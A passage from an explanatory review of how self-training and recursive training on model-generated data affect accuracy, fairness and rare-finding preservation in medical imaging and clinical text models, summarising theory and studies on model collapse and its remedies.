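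A hospital with unlabelled images can only estimate the ideal accuracy it needs to calculate the ratio. The ratio is also unstable when accuracy is already close to the ideal. If accuracy is 90% and the ideal is 91%, one percentage point of random variation changes the ratio by 1.

Applied to the error limits, the formula gives a rough condition for harm. With hard pseudo-labels and clear-cut true labels, the ratio is approximately

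1 − e · (N_U / N) / Δ, where Δ = √(2 log(4/δ) / N_L) − √(2 log(4/δ) / N),

and N_L is the number of labelled cases. Δ stands for the benefit of having more data. The ratio turns negative when the harm from wrong labels exceeds it. In the example above, the ratios are about 0.8 for the group with a 5% teacher error and 0.3 for the group with 20%, and a group would start to lose at about 27%. With 400 labelled cases out of 10,000 it would start to lose at about 12%, because it has less to gain from extra data. Nobody should use these numbers to plan a project, but they show why a teacher that is good enough for one group may be harmful for another.

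### Photographs, questions and toxic comments

Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction with three methods. MixMatch averages a model's predictions over several distorted copies of an image, sharpens the average and uses the result as a pseudo-label. UDA trains the model to give the same prediction for an original and a distorted copy. The third method, MixText, is for text.

Classes with higher starting accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic. Some of the weakest classes had ratios near zero. Results were worse when labels were few and uneven. With 20 labels for each of five photo classes and 10 for each of the other five, two classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four under UDA.

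Some classes that started below 30% accuracy still gained. Zhu and colleagues think repeated relabelling helps, because it lets practical methods fix some early mistakes that their two-round analysis treats as permanent.

On CIFAR-100, the models learned 20 broad categories, and the test measured accuracy on 100 narrower ones inside them. This setup is closer to the medical problem, where a disease label covers patients of different ages and disease subtypes. Some of the narrower categories had negative benefit ratios. Self-training became more useful and more even as the number of labels per narrow category rose from 5 to 40. The average benefit ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.66, and its standard deviation across categories fell from 0.33 to 0.17.

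The Jigsaw data are online comments labeled as toxic or not and tagged with the racial groups they mention. The table gives the benefit ratio for each combination of toxicity label and racial group.

| Comments | Unbalanced | Labelled data balanced | All data balanced | All balanced, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Toxic, Black | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
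| Toxic, Latin | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Toxic, white | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Non-toxic, Black | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Non-toxic, Latin | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Non-toxic, white | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

In the unbalanced data, with 400 labelled comments, the ratio was negative for toxic comments that mention white people and for harmless comments that mention Black or Latin people. Toxic comments that mention white people were the most numerous of the eight types, so the types with negative ratios weren't simply the rarest.

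For three of the four racial groups, the model improved on one kind of comment and got worse on the other. It got better at catching toxic comments about Black and Latin people but worse at recognising harmless ones, and the reverse was true for comments about white people. The model seems partly to have changed how readily it calls a comment toxic, depending on whom the comment mentions. A medical detector that changed in the same way would become more sensitive but less specific for one group of patients, and less sensitive but more specific for another.

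The individual ratios are uncertain. Only 511 harmless comments mention Latin people, and about a tenth of those were in the test set, so each test comment changes the measured accuracy by about two points.

Balancing means sampling comments from rare groups more often, so that each group has equal weight in training. Balancing only the labelled comments left two negative ratios, and balancing the unlabelled ones as well left one. Balancing unlabelled comments isn't practical, because it requires the missing labels. Adding more labels removed the last negative ratio. (The new total is 800 in the main text, but the appendix lists the same figures under 1,200.) Across the four set-ups, the average ratio rose only from 0.12 to 0.15, so the benefit mostly became more even.

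The toxic-comment dataset in WILDS 2.0 had many more labelled examples, and self-training barely changed accuracy on its worst-performing group. This fits the finding that more labels make losses less likely.

True labels from the target population can help even more. In *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), a model that classified faces as male or female had a 49-point accuracy gap between the sexes on one photo collection. Training on labelled faces from a different collection cut the gap to 26 points. Further training on a labelled mix that included faces from the first collection cut it to less than one point.

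None of these data are medical. They show that self-training can help some groups and harm others even when the average improves, but not how often this happens to patients.

### When a student corrects its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that a student can be much more accurate than its teacher under certain conditions. For example, five X-rays of pneumonia might be so similar that small distortions could turn one into another. The teacher labels four correctly and one wrongly. The student has to give all five the same label while disagreeing with the teacher as little as possible. Choosing the correct label means disagreeing once and choosing the wrong label means disagreeing four times, so the student labels all five correctly. If the teacher had labelled four wrongly and one correctly, the student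 would label all five wrongly.

The theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of the cases in every class. It also requires similar cases to lie close together. Two images are neighbours if their slightly distorted versions overlap. For any set of cases in a class that is no larger than the teacher's worst share of mistakes, the set and its neighbours together must be more than three times as large as the set alone, or else fill the whole class. Wei and colleagues call this expansion. Finally, distortions must rarely change the true answer. If μ is the share of cases where they can, the student's error is at most

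2/(c − 1) · (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where c is the smaller of two numbers: the expansion factor, and 1 divided by the teacher's worst error rate in any class.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of each class, the expansion factor is 7 and μ is 1%. Then the student's error is at most 5.7%. If the teacher is wrong on 30% of each class, c falls to 3.3 and the limit is about 29%, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of only about one percentage point.

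A new hospital may not meet these conditions. The limit of one third applies to the new hospital's own patients, and to healthy and sick patients separately. The NIH pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues, with its threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, wrongly flagged about three quarters of healthy patients even at its home hospital, so it would exceed the limit as a teacher. A different threshold might fix that, but choosing one requires labels.

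Expansion is harder to check because it concerns all the images a hospital could produce, and any real collection is too sparse a sample of them. Wei and colleagues had to use an image generator to show that expansion was realistic for photographs. Expansion is also the condition most likely to fail for a distinct patient group. Suppose children make up 5% of the pneumonia cases and the teacher mislabels all of them. The teacher can still be right on 95% of the class. But if no permitted distortion makes a child's chest look like an adult's, the children's images have only each other as neighbours, so there are no correct labels nearby to outweigh the wrong ones.

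In medicine, distortions can also change the correct label, for example when a crop removes a small tumour. Still, the theorem helps explain why distorting images matters so much, and why Noisy Student did better on tumours than on wheat or molecules. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the weaker classifier Rusak and colleagues tested on infographics misclassified most of them and still improved slightly.

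### When the change is gradual

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied populations that change in small steps. They trained a model to classify American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935 as male or female, and it was 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised accuracy to 77%, and self-training on all the unlabelled photos at once raised it to 79%. Accuracy reached 84% when the model went through the decades in order and retrained on its own labels at each step.

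For the theory, each case has to move less in one step than the model's margin, its distance from the boundary between the classes. The proportions of the classes must stay the same, and a simple, accurate classifier must exist at every step. After one step, the student's loss (a score from 0 to 1 that also penalises hesitant predictions) is at most

2/(1 − ρR) · (teacher's loss) + (best possible loss) + (sampling error),

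where ρ is the furthest any case moves and 1/R is the margin. If cases move by half the margin, the first factor is 4. Starting with a loss of 1%, and a best possible loss of 1% at each step, the limit grows to 5%, 21% and 85% over three steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Kumar and colleagues constructed examples in which the loss really does grow exponentially. They also showed that self-training can double a model's loss when the population hasn't changed at all.

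Ageing scanners or a slowly ageing local population might fit this theory. A move to a new hospital usually doesn't, because the scanner, the patients and the proportion who are sick can all change at once. For example, the very different pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH break the rule about class proportions.

An experiment with handwritten digits suggests that a hospital group would gain little from self-training if it only added a few more of the new hospital's images in each round. When the digits rotated slowly from upright to about 60 degrees, gradual self-training raised accuracy from 32% to 88%. When each step instead mixed in a larger share of fully rotated digits, with none at intermediate angles, accuracy reached only 34%, about the same as training on the rotated digits directly.

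### When the shortcut is weak

A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the new population. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training can teach a model to ignore such a feature. Their proof requires the starting model to be fairly accurate on the new population and not rely much on the spurious feature. The genuine features must separate the classes well, without isolated clusters of cases, and the spurious feature must be unrelated to the right answer in the new population.

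The proof uses the loss exp(−|t|), which falls as the model becomes more confident. Here t is the model's score, and its sign gives the prediction. Suppose the genuine features contribute 3 to the score and the spurious one randomly adds or subtracts 1. The average loss is (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²)/2, or 0.077. Without the spurious feature it would be e⁻³, or 0.050, so training reduces that feature's influence. If the genuine features contribute 0, the loss is 0.37 with the spurious feature and 1 without it, so training increases the feature's influence because it makes the model appear more confident.

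Self-training can fail when most patients are easy to classify and a minority are hard. If the model is already very confident about the majority, their loss is close to zero and they have almost no influence on training. The hard cases then dominate and can push the model towards the spurious feature. Chen and colleagues give this as one of two examples of failure, and the requirement about isolated clusters is meant to exclude it.

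In their experiments, a small change in the training data decided whether self-training raised or lowered accuracy. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the digit 95% of the time in training but was random in the test. Self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the colour matched 97% of the time in training, the starting model was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered this to 67%. On celebrity photographs, where hair colour had perfectly predicted gender during training, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%.

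The condition that the spurious feature be unrelated to the answer is likely to fail in hospitals. For example, a model trained at Mount Sinai could learn to treat signs of a portable machine as evidence of pneumonia, because unstable inpatients there had portable scans. If the new hospital also uses portable machines for its sickest patients, the feature still predicts disease there, and there is no clear reason to expect self-training to stop the model from using it. Healthy patients with portable scans and sick patients without them would then be most at risk of a wrong label.

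### What happens over many rounds

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) trained long chains of classifiers, each on labels from the one before. The same generator produced the images throughout, so only the labels could get worse. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points over 40 generations. Differences between groups also grew, and on one of the sets the gap in error rates between colours widened by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On face images labelled by race and age, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within 10 generations.

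Each new model had nearly 100% accuracy when measured against the previous model's labels, with hardly any difference between groups, so a developer who treated those labels as the truth would have seen no problem.

This was a harsh test, since every label came from the previous model. The models did much better when half of the training data were real. *Data Feedback Loops* by Taori and Hashimoto (2023) also found that bias grows less if a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. Suppose 30% of a group of similar-looking patients have a disease. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label them all healthy, and the disease disappears from the group's records. A model that labels 30% of them as sick preserves the rate, although it may pick the wrong patients.

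Wyllie and colleagues also tried filling each training batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label, as far as a fixed budget allowed. This reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets. It failed on the dataset of faces labelled by race and age, because the generator produced too few convincing images of most racial groups. The method also relies on the previous model's labels, so a rare group's wrong labels may appear more often in training than before.

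### Evidence from medical images

Unequal results from self-training start with a teacher model that performs better on some groups than others, which is common in medicine. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) cites a systematic audit in which nearly all medical imaging models performed unevenly across age, sex or race.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) examines what happens when a model learns from labels that are wrong for one group. The researchers trained models to classify breast density in mammograms from Emory University, and deliberately mislabelled images from one group. In some experiments the group was defined by the manufacturer of the machine, which a model can recognise from the image. In others the model couldn't easily tell the group apart from the rest. Both the size of the group and how recognisable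 it was affected what the models learned.

When the mislabelled group was the larger one and the model could recognise it, sensitivity for that group depended heavily on the labels in the validation set, the data developers use to make choices during training. Sensitivity was 0.898 when those labels were correct and 0.518 when they contained the same kind of error.

This study simulated the mistakes, so it isn't a direct test of self-training. But a teacher that consistently misreads one manufacturer's images would produce labels with similar mistakes. If developers also used those labels for validation, they could choose the model that best reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

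## What happens when generative models learn from their own clinical reports and images?

Researchers agree that a generative model that trains only on its own output loses rare findings first and most of its variety later. They disagree about how well real data prevent this, partly because they measure the loss differently. In medicine, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a severe collapse in reports and X-ray images within four generations. But most of its models trained on no real reports or images after the first generation, and it tested none at an outside hospital.

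### How a rare finding disappears

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 reports, and one of them mentions a rare finding. The simplest generative model copies frequencies, so each report it writes mentions the finding with probability 1/1,000. If it writes 1,000 reports, the chance that none of them mentions the finding is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If a model's generated reports never mention a finding, a model trained only on them gives that finding a probability of zero, and so does every later model trained only on its predecessor's reports.

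If the finding survives the first round, it can still disappear in the next. Each mention leads to a random number of mentions in the next generation, one on average. Write q_k for the chance that the finding has disappeared by generation k. Then q₀ is 0, and to a close approximation

q_k = exp(−(1 − q_{k−1})),

which gives 0.37, 0.53, 0.63 and 0.69 for the first four generations. A finding that starts with m mentions disappears only if the descendants of all m die out, so its chance is q_k to the power m. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove a result from which these figures follow.

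| Reports with the finding at the start | Lost by generation 1 | Lost by generation 4 | Lost by generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 69% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15% | 42% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | practically never | practically never | 0.02% |

The time a model takes to lose a finding grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the finding is mentioned. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model that reproduces frequencies accurately will take very many rounds to lose anything fairly common.

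Averages across archives can hide the loss of a finding. The expected number of mentions stays at one in every generation, but by the fourth, the finding is absent from 69% of simulated archives and appears about three times on average in the rest. A hospital has only one archive, so it can lose the finding even when the average across many archives doesn't change.

Chance can also make a finding more common. If 20% of reports mention it at the start, the probability is 80% that eventually no report will mention it and 20% that every report will.

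### Measurements lose their spread

Something similar happens to quantities such as the width of the heart on an X-ray. Suppose a model learns a normal distribution from n measurements, generates n new ones, and the next model learns from those. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the estimate comes out slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k generations the expected variance is

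(1 − 1/n)^k · σ²,

where σ² is the variance fitted to the real data. With 100 measurements it shrinks by 1% a generation and halves after about 69. With 1,000 it shrinks by only 0.1% a generation.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance in any single run still eventually falls to zero. For example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves 75% of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs in which it grows very large keep the average constant.

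This too is slow. Suresh and colleagues put the time to collapse at roughly n generations.

### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare events early model collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. They trace both to three kinds of error: samples are finite, the model may not be able to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version the model could represent. The frequency-copying model has only the first kind of error, so real networks can collapse faster.

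One experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia text. The model trained on the real text and then wrote a continuation for every block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The next model trained on those continuations, and so on for up to nine generations.

Perplexity, the measure used here, is 1 divided by the typical probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and a perplexity of 100 is like guessing among 100 equally likely tokens. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations, which trained on no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points (on one reading of an ambiguous sentence in the paper) but stayed far below 115. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real text, the increase was minor. Those models trained for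 ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

Later generations of the model produced more sequences that were very likely under the first model, along with a small share of errors that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help and roughly doubled perplexity.

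### Replacing real data or adding to them

In all these examples, each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic because old data usually stay available. They trained small language models on children's stories and compared two policies. When new stories replaced the old ones, the error on the original stories rose with every generation. When the new stories joined the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment measures drift from a starting collection, not from human writing.)

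The accumulating models also had more data in total. To control for this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave another series of models equally large training sets of only new stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

The mathematical argument uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation keeps the same T sets of inputs and generates new answers from its own predictions plus random noise of variance σ². Let C = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the error of the first model, which trained on real data. With replacement, the noise of every generation adds up, so the nth model's error is nC. With accumulation, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore has 1/i of the effect on the model and 1/i² of the effect on the squared error. The total is

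C · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds C · π²/6, or about 1.64C.

The table gives the error as a multiple of C. For comparison, the last column shows the error when every batch is real and T is much larger than d.

| Models so far | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate | All data real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
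| No limit | grows without limit | grows without limit | 1.64 | 0 |

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but after 20 rounds the model has 20 times as much data and a larger error than it started with. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues (2024) similarly found that accumulating synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir (2025) as showing that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

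Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a different situation, in which new real data arrive in every round. Their model estimates how often each of several outcomes occurs. Let α be the share of each new training set that comes from the real source, and n its size. If both stay fixed, the expected squared error settles at

R₀ / (1 − (1 − α)² · (n − 1)/n),

where R₀ is the error of the first model. For large n, that is about 5.3 times R₀ with 10% real data, 2.3 times with 25%, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.07 times with 75%. With none, it climbs to n times R₀. If the training sets keep growing and the real share doesn't shrink towards zero, the error falls to zero, even though nobody knows which examples are real. Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that a round without new real information can't improve the estimate, so on their account accumulation alone can at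 best limit the damage.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its regression model, as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, because a consistent error in a fixed share of the data doesn't average out as random noise does. This is compatible with the other results. The synthetic source's error stays fixed here, whereas in Bakshi and Chakraborty's model the source improves along with the model. Dohmatob and colleagues also use "collapse" in a milder sense, to mean that improvement stops, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that error grows without limit.

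The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training at large scale. Mixing natural text with model-rephrased versions of real text could improve results. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with a large share of natural text. By loose analogy, an AI scribe that rewords a doctor's account may do less harm to an archive than a model that composes the whole note.

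A limit on average error does little to prevent a model from forgetting rare diseases. For example, if 60% of 1,000 reports are normal, 39.9% show a common disease and 0.1% show a rare one, the first model's expected squared error, R₀, is about 0.0005. Forgetting the rare disease entirely adds at most 0.000002, less than half a per cent of R₀.

Accumulation does protect rare findings in the frequency-copying model, since the original report never leaves the archive. It can still become diluted. If four batches of 1,000 new reports join the original 1,000, the chance that none of them mentions the finding is

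exp(−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)) ≈ 12%,

and the finding then appears once in 5,000 reports instead of once in 1,000. Real networks may lose it altogether. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image generator on celebrity photographs under accumulation, it still produced faces of both sexes, but glasses and accessories disappeared even though the original photographs remained in the training set. The error of this generator also kept rising slowly, unlike that of the language models.

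### Six clinical tests

He and colleagues repeated the process with several kinds of clinical data. They trained generation 0 on real data and each of generations 1 to 4 on the previous generation's output.

| Task | Real data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Write radiology reports | 216,307 reports | GPT-2 |
| Write general clinical notes | 790 notes | GPT-2 |
| Write glaucoma notes | 1,000 notes | Qwen3-8B |
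| Write discharge instructions for a given patient | 9,464 discharge summaries | GPT-2 Medium |
| Write reports on real chest X-rays | 9,781 X-rays with reports | R2GenGPT, which combines an image model with Llama 2 |
| Generate chest X-rays | 5,534 X-rays | A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image |

Every generation started again from the original pretrained model, which helps to rule out repeated training as a cause of the decline. The decline therefore comes mainly from the data. The models are small or old by current standards; Qwen3-8B is recent but small.

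The training was extreme in that, except in the tests of remedies, later training sets contained no real reports or images from generation 0, though the model that wrote X-ray reports was still given real X-rays. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work, but those hospitals still have their older records, and their doctors edit and sign the new ones. The study shows what could happen in an archive without these protections, though probably faster than it would happen in a real one.

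### What happened to the text

In the radiology reports, the number of different words fell from 12,078 to about 200. In a sample of reports from generation 4, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared, while pneumonia, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs remained. In the general clinical notes, unique medical terms fell from 656 to 222, and perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787.

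A growing vocabulary doesn't always mean that a model is improving. The vocabulary of the glaucoma notes grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but most of the new words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

Giving the model a patient's diagnoses and medications didn't prevent the decline. Useful discharge advice, such as when to take medication or seek urgent care, fell from 7.9 to 1.2 instances per 1,000 words. The overlap between the patient's details and the model's instructions almost disappeared.

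Chance alone can't explain such a rapid loss. A finding in 1% of the 216,307 reports would appear about 2,160 times, and the frequency-copying model would practically never lose it in four generations. A more likely cause is how the models sample words. In the tests of remedies, for example, GPT-2 sampled only from the most likely words, which together made up 95% of the probability. If the model gives "no fracture" a probability of 99% and "fracture" 1% at some point in a report, it will never write "fracture" there, so a rare finding can disappear in one generation.

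A setting called temperature has a similar effect when it is below 1, because it makes likely words even likelier. At the 0.7 used in those tests, a word with a 1% chance drops to about 0.14% in the first round and 0.008% in the second, even without the cut-off. In 5,000 reports, 50 mentions would become 7 and then probably none. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that replacement caused a faster decline at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence, so their models also favoured common phrases. These results fit Taori and Hashimoto's finding that bias grows less when a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. A hospital could therefore slow the loss by loosening these restrictions when its model generates training text, but this would also let through more errors.

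### Reassuring reports on real X-rays

The test with real X-rays comes closest to a diagnostic task. All the images were real, and only the reports the model learned from were synthetic.

| Measure | Generation 0 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 8,186 | 94 |
| Reports unlike any other | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Average sensitivity for five serious findings | 80% | 8% |
| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |
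| Reports with invented content | about 20% | about 20% |

False reassurance means a report of "no acute findings" when a serious abnormality is present. The model's reports began to omit diseases that were present, and patients with pneumonia, heart failure or a lung mass received the same stock text. Reports of diseases that patients did not have did not become more common.

The generation settings forced every report to be between 80 and 120 tokens long, so the steady average of about 68 words is little evidence of stability. The settings also included a strong repetition penalty of 2.0, the same value that had worsened results for Shumailov and colleagues. Some of the damage may come from these settings.

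Several of the figures conflict. In one analysis, the model's detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%, while in another, the share of images it labels with pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. Yet 95.2% of reports also describe the image as normal. One possible explanation is that the stock text included the phrase "no pneumothorax" and the second analysis counted it as a diagnosis. The figures for effusion (fluid around the lungs) also conflict, with detection close to zero in one place and a stable rate in another.

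The share of normal reports at generation 0 is 60% in a figure caption but 40.1% in the text. A combined safety score falls by 55% in one passage and 70% in another; the reported scores, 0.843 and 0.381, match the 55% drop. The false reassurance rate of 40.3% is also hard to interpret. If 95.2% of reports call the image normal, nearly all sick patients must be getting normal reports, so the rate makes sense only as a share of all reports, including those on healthy patients. The direction of the change is clear, but none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of risk in a real hospital.

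The real test cases came from the same sources as the training data, which for the X-rays was a single American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The study therefore can't show whether patients elsewhere would be affected more or less. An ordinary test on real cases from the same hospital would have exposed the problem, but in the WILDS 2.0 tumour test, that kind of check would not have exposed the problems with Pseudo-Label and FixMatch.

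### Generated X-rays and the patients in them

The X-ray generator worked with small images, 128 pixels wide. He et al. compared its output with real X-rays using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far two collections of images differ in their visual features. The distance grew from 22.9 in the first synthetic generation to 115.9 in the fourth. Enlarged hearts and other common findings remained fairly stable, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became rarer.

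The patients' apparent sex and age also shifted, with the male share rising from 53% to about 70% and ages clustering around 60. Generated X-rays don't show real patients, so age and sex are estimated from the images. If the estimation method tends to classify blurred images as male, part of the shift could be measurement error. If the shift is real, any training set built from these images would underrepresent women, who made up almost half of the original patients.

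He and colleagues also trained disease classifiers on 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic X-rays and tested both on 500 real ones. The classifiers trained on synthetic images had an AUROC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both effusion and fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve results. With only 500 test images, the results for rare findings such as fractures may be based on very few cases. Other generators have done better in a single round of use, particularly at new hospitals.

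### What the physicians changed

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which model generation each came from. Each of 25 patients had four summaries, one from each generation. In this part of the study, generation 1 is the model trained on real summaries, so generation 3 has been through two rounds of training on synthetic ones.

The two physicians changed 56.8% of the text from generation 1 (confidence interval 46.9% to 66.7%) and 65.4% from generation 2, a difference within the margin of error. In generations 3 and 4 they changed 87.6% on average and kept less than 22% of the model's words, an increase too large to be chance. The physicians agreed fairly well with each other. But the model was already poor after training on real summaries, and a better one might lose more quality or might keep it for longer.

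He and colleagues argue that review by doctors won't keep bad text out of the archive, because a hurried reader can miss problems in a fluent report. That may well be true, but this experiment doesn't show it, because the two physicians had time to edit carefully and rewrote most of the bad text. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure how much doctors correct during a normal working day.

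### Adding real data, more data or better data

He and colleagues used GPT-2 to test remedies on radiology reports. Each training set had 5,000 reports, except in the test of larger volumes. The first model's perplexity on real reports was about 5.4, judging from the increases reported in the paper.

| Training data | Perplexity on its own output | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| No real data | 1.08 | 211.5 |
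| 25% real | 1.06 | 8.19 |
| 50% real | 1.09 | 6.81 |
| 75% real | 1.21 | 6.21 |
| No real data, growing to 25,000 reports | 1.09 | 346.6 |

With no real data, the model predicted each next word in its own reports with near certainty but was very bad at predicting real reports. Its perplexity on real reports was 196 times its perplexity on its own, though another passage gives the ratio as 140. The paper also gives two values, 1.06 and 1.49, for the 25% model's perplexity on its own output. If a hospital's archive consisted mostly of this model's reports, a test on recent records would give a nearly perfect score. Wyllie and colleagues' classifiers looked just as good when scored against the previous model's labels.

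Most of the benefit on real text came from the first 25% of real data. He and colleagues recommend at least 50% to 75%, which is reasonable as a precaution, but the further gains in perplexity were small. Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula follows a similar curve, with steep improvement at first and little beyond 50%. The match is only rough because their model receives new real data each round, while He and colleagues drew repeatedly from the same base collection.

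Variety was harder to preserve. The model trained with 25% real data still predicted real reports fairly well, but it used 43 different words in its output, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained with no real data. A hospital that wants to train later models on such output should therefore check the output itself as well as the model's perplexity on real text.

For images, He and colleagues found no steady improvement as the share of real data rose. Training on 75% real data reduced the distortion in age to 7.6 years, from 10.3 with purely synthetic data, but 25% real data made no difference. The male share came closest to the original with 50% real data, at 52.6%.

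They also conclude that adding synthetic data speeds up the collapse of text, but the evidence is weak. Perplexity on real reports was higher with the larger training sets, but the smaller sets' perplexity of 211.5 had a standard deviation of 209.0. If that reflects differences between runs, the gap could easily be due to chance. The larger sets also preserved slightly more vocabulary (84 words against 62) and more medical terms (30 against 18). In the control by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, larger synthetic sets slowed the decline. For X-rays, expanding the set fivefold improved image quality by about 10% and left the male share unchanged at 74.2%. More synthetic data clearly can't replace real data, whether or not it does extra harm.

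Filtering worked somewhat better. He and colleagues used a separate language model to measure how close each report was to the real ones, then kept the closest 75% of synthetic reports and the most unusual half of the real reports. With 25% real data, this raised the output vocabulary from 43 to 93 words but left perplexity on real reports almost the same, at 8.09. Much of the gain may come from choosing unusual real reports, which are the most likely to contain rare findings. For X-rays, filtering with 25% real data improved image quality by 40%, almost as much as using 50% real data without a filter.

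Another kind of filter tries to remove synthetic records altogether. Suppose a detector wrongly discards a share e₁ of real records and wrongly keeps a share e₂ of synthetic ones. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that the real share then rises from α to

α(1 − e₁) / (α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂).

If 25% of records are real, and the detector discards 10% of the real ones and keeps 20% of the synthetic ones, the real share rises to 60%, but only 37.5% of the records remain. Detection gets harder as the generator improves, because synthetic records become more like real ones.

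### Clinical model autophagy

In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a viewpoint article, Shih (2026), a physician in Taiwan, mainly proposes that hospitals record which text came from a model, so that they don't need a detector to identify it. "Clinical model autophagy" is Shih's name for a loop in which medical models train on unverified AI-written records and gradually lose the ability to diagnose. Shih predicts that such models would remain fluent and get the numbers right but interpret them too mildly. In Shih's example, a model correctly reports high tracer uptake on a cancer scan but describes a growing tumour as normal activity.

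Shih acknowledges that nobody has observed this at scale and that the timeline is speculative. Shih bases much of the medical argument on the February 2026 medRxiv version of He and colleagues' paper, so the article is not independent evidence. Shih also writes that training on synthetic data "inevitably" leads to collapse, which is too strong given the results on accumulation and fresh real data. Some of He and colleagues' results fit the prediction, especially the reassuring reports on abnormal X-rays, but others don't. By generation 4, consecutive sentences in the general clinical notes were almost unrelated, which a doctor would notice at once.

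Shih wants hospitals to attach a tamper-evident mark to every AI-assisted entry and to keep a separate store of records that doctors wrote without AI. The accumulation results support keeping such a store, since an old report of a rare disease stays available for training no matter how many synthetic reports are added later. But the store would have to keep growing, because a fixed collection has no information about new diseases, treatments or scanners. As more doctors use AI to write their notes, unassisted records may come from a shrinking and unusual group of clinics. Shih also warns that human-written records contain biases too, and recommends regular checks on which patients the store represents.

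## When does synthetic data improve accuracy at unseen hospitals?

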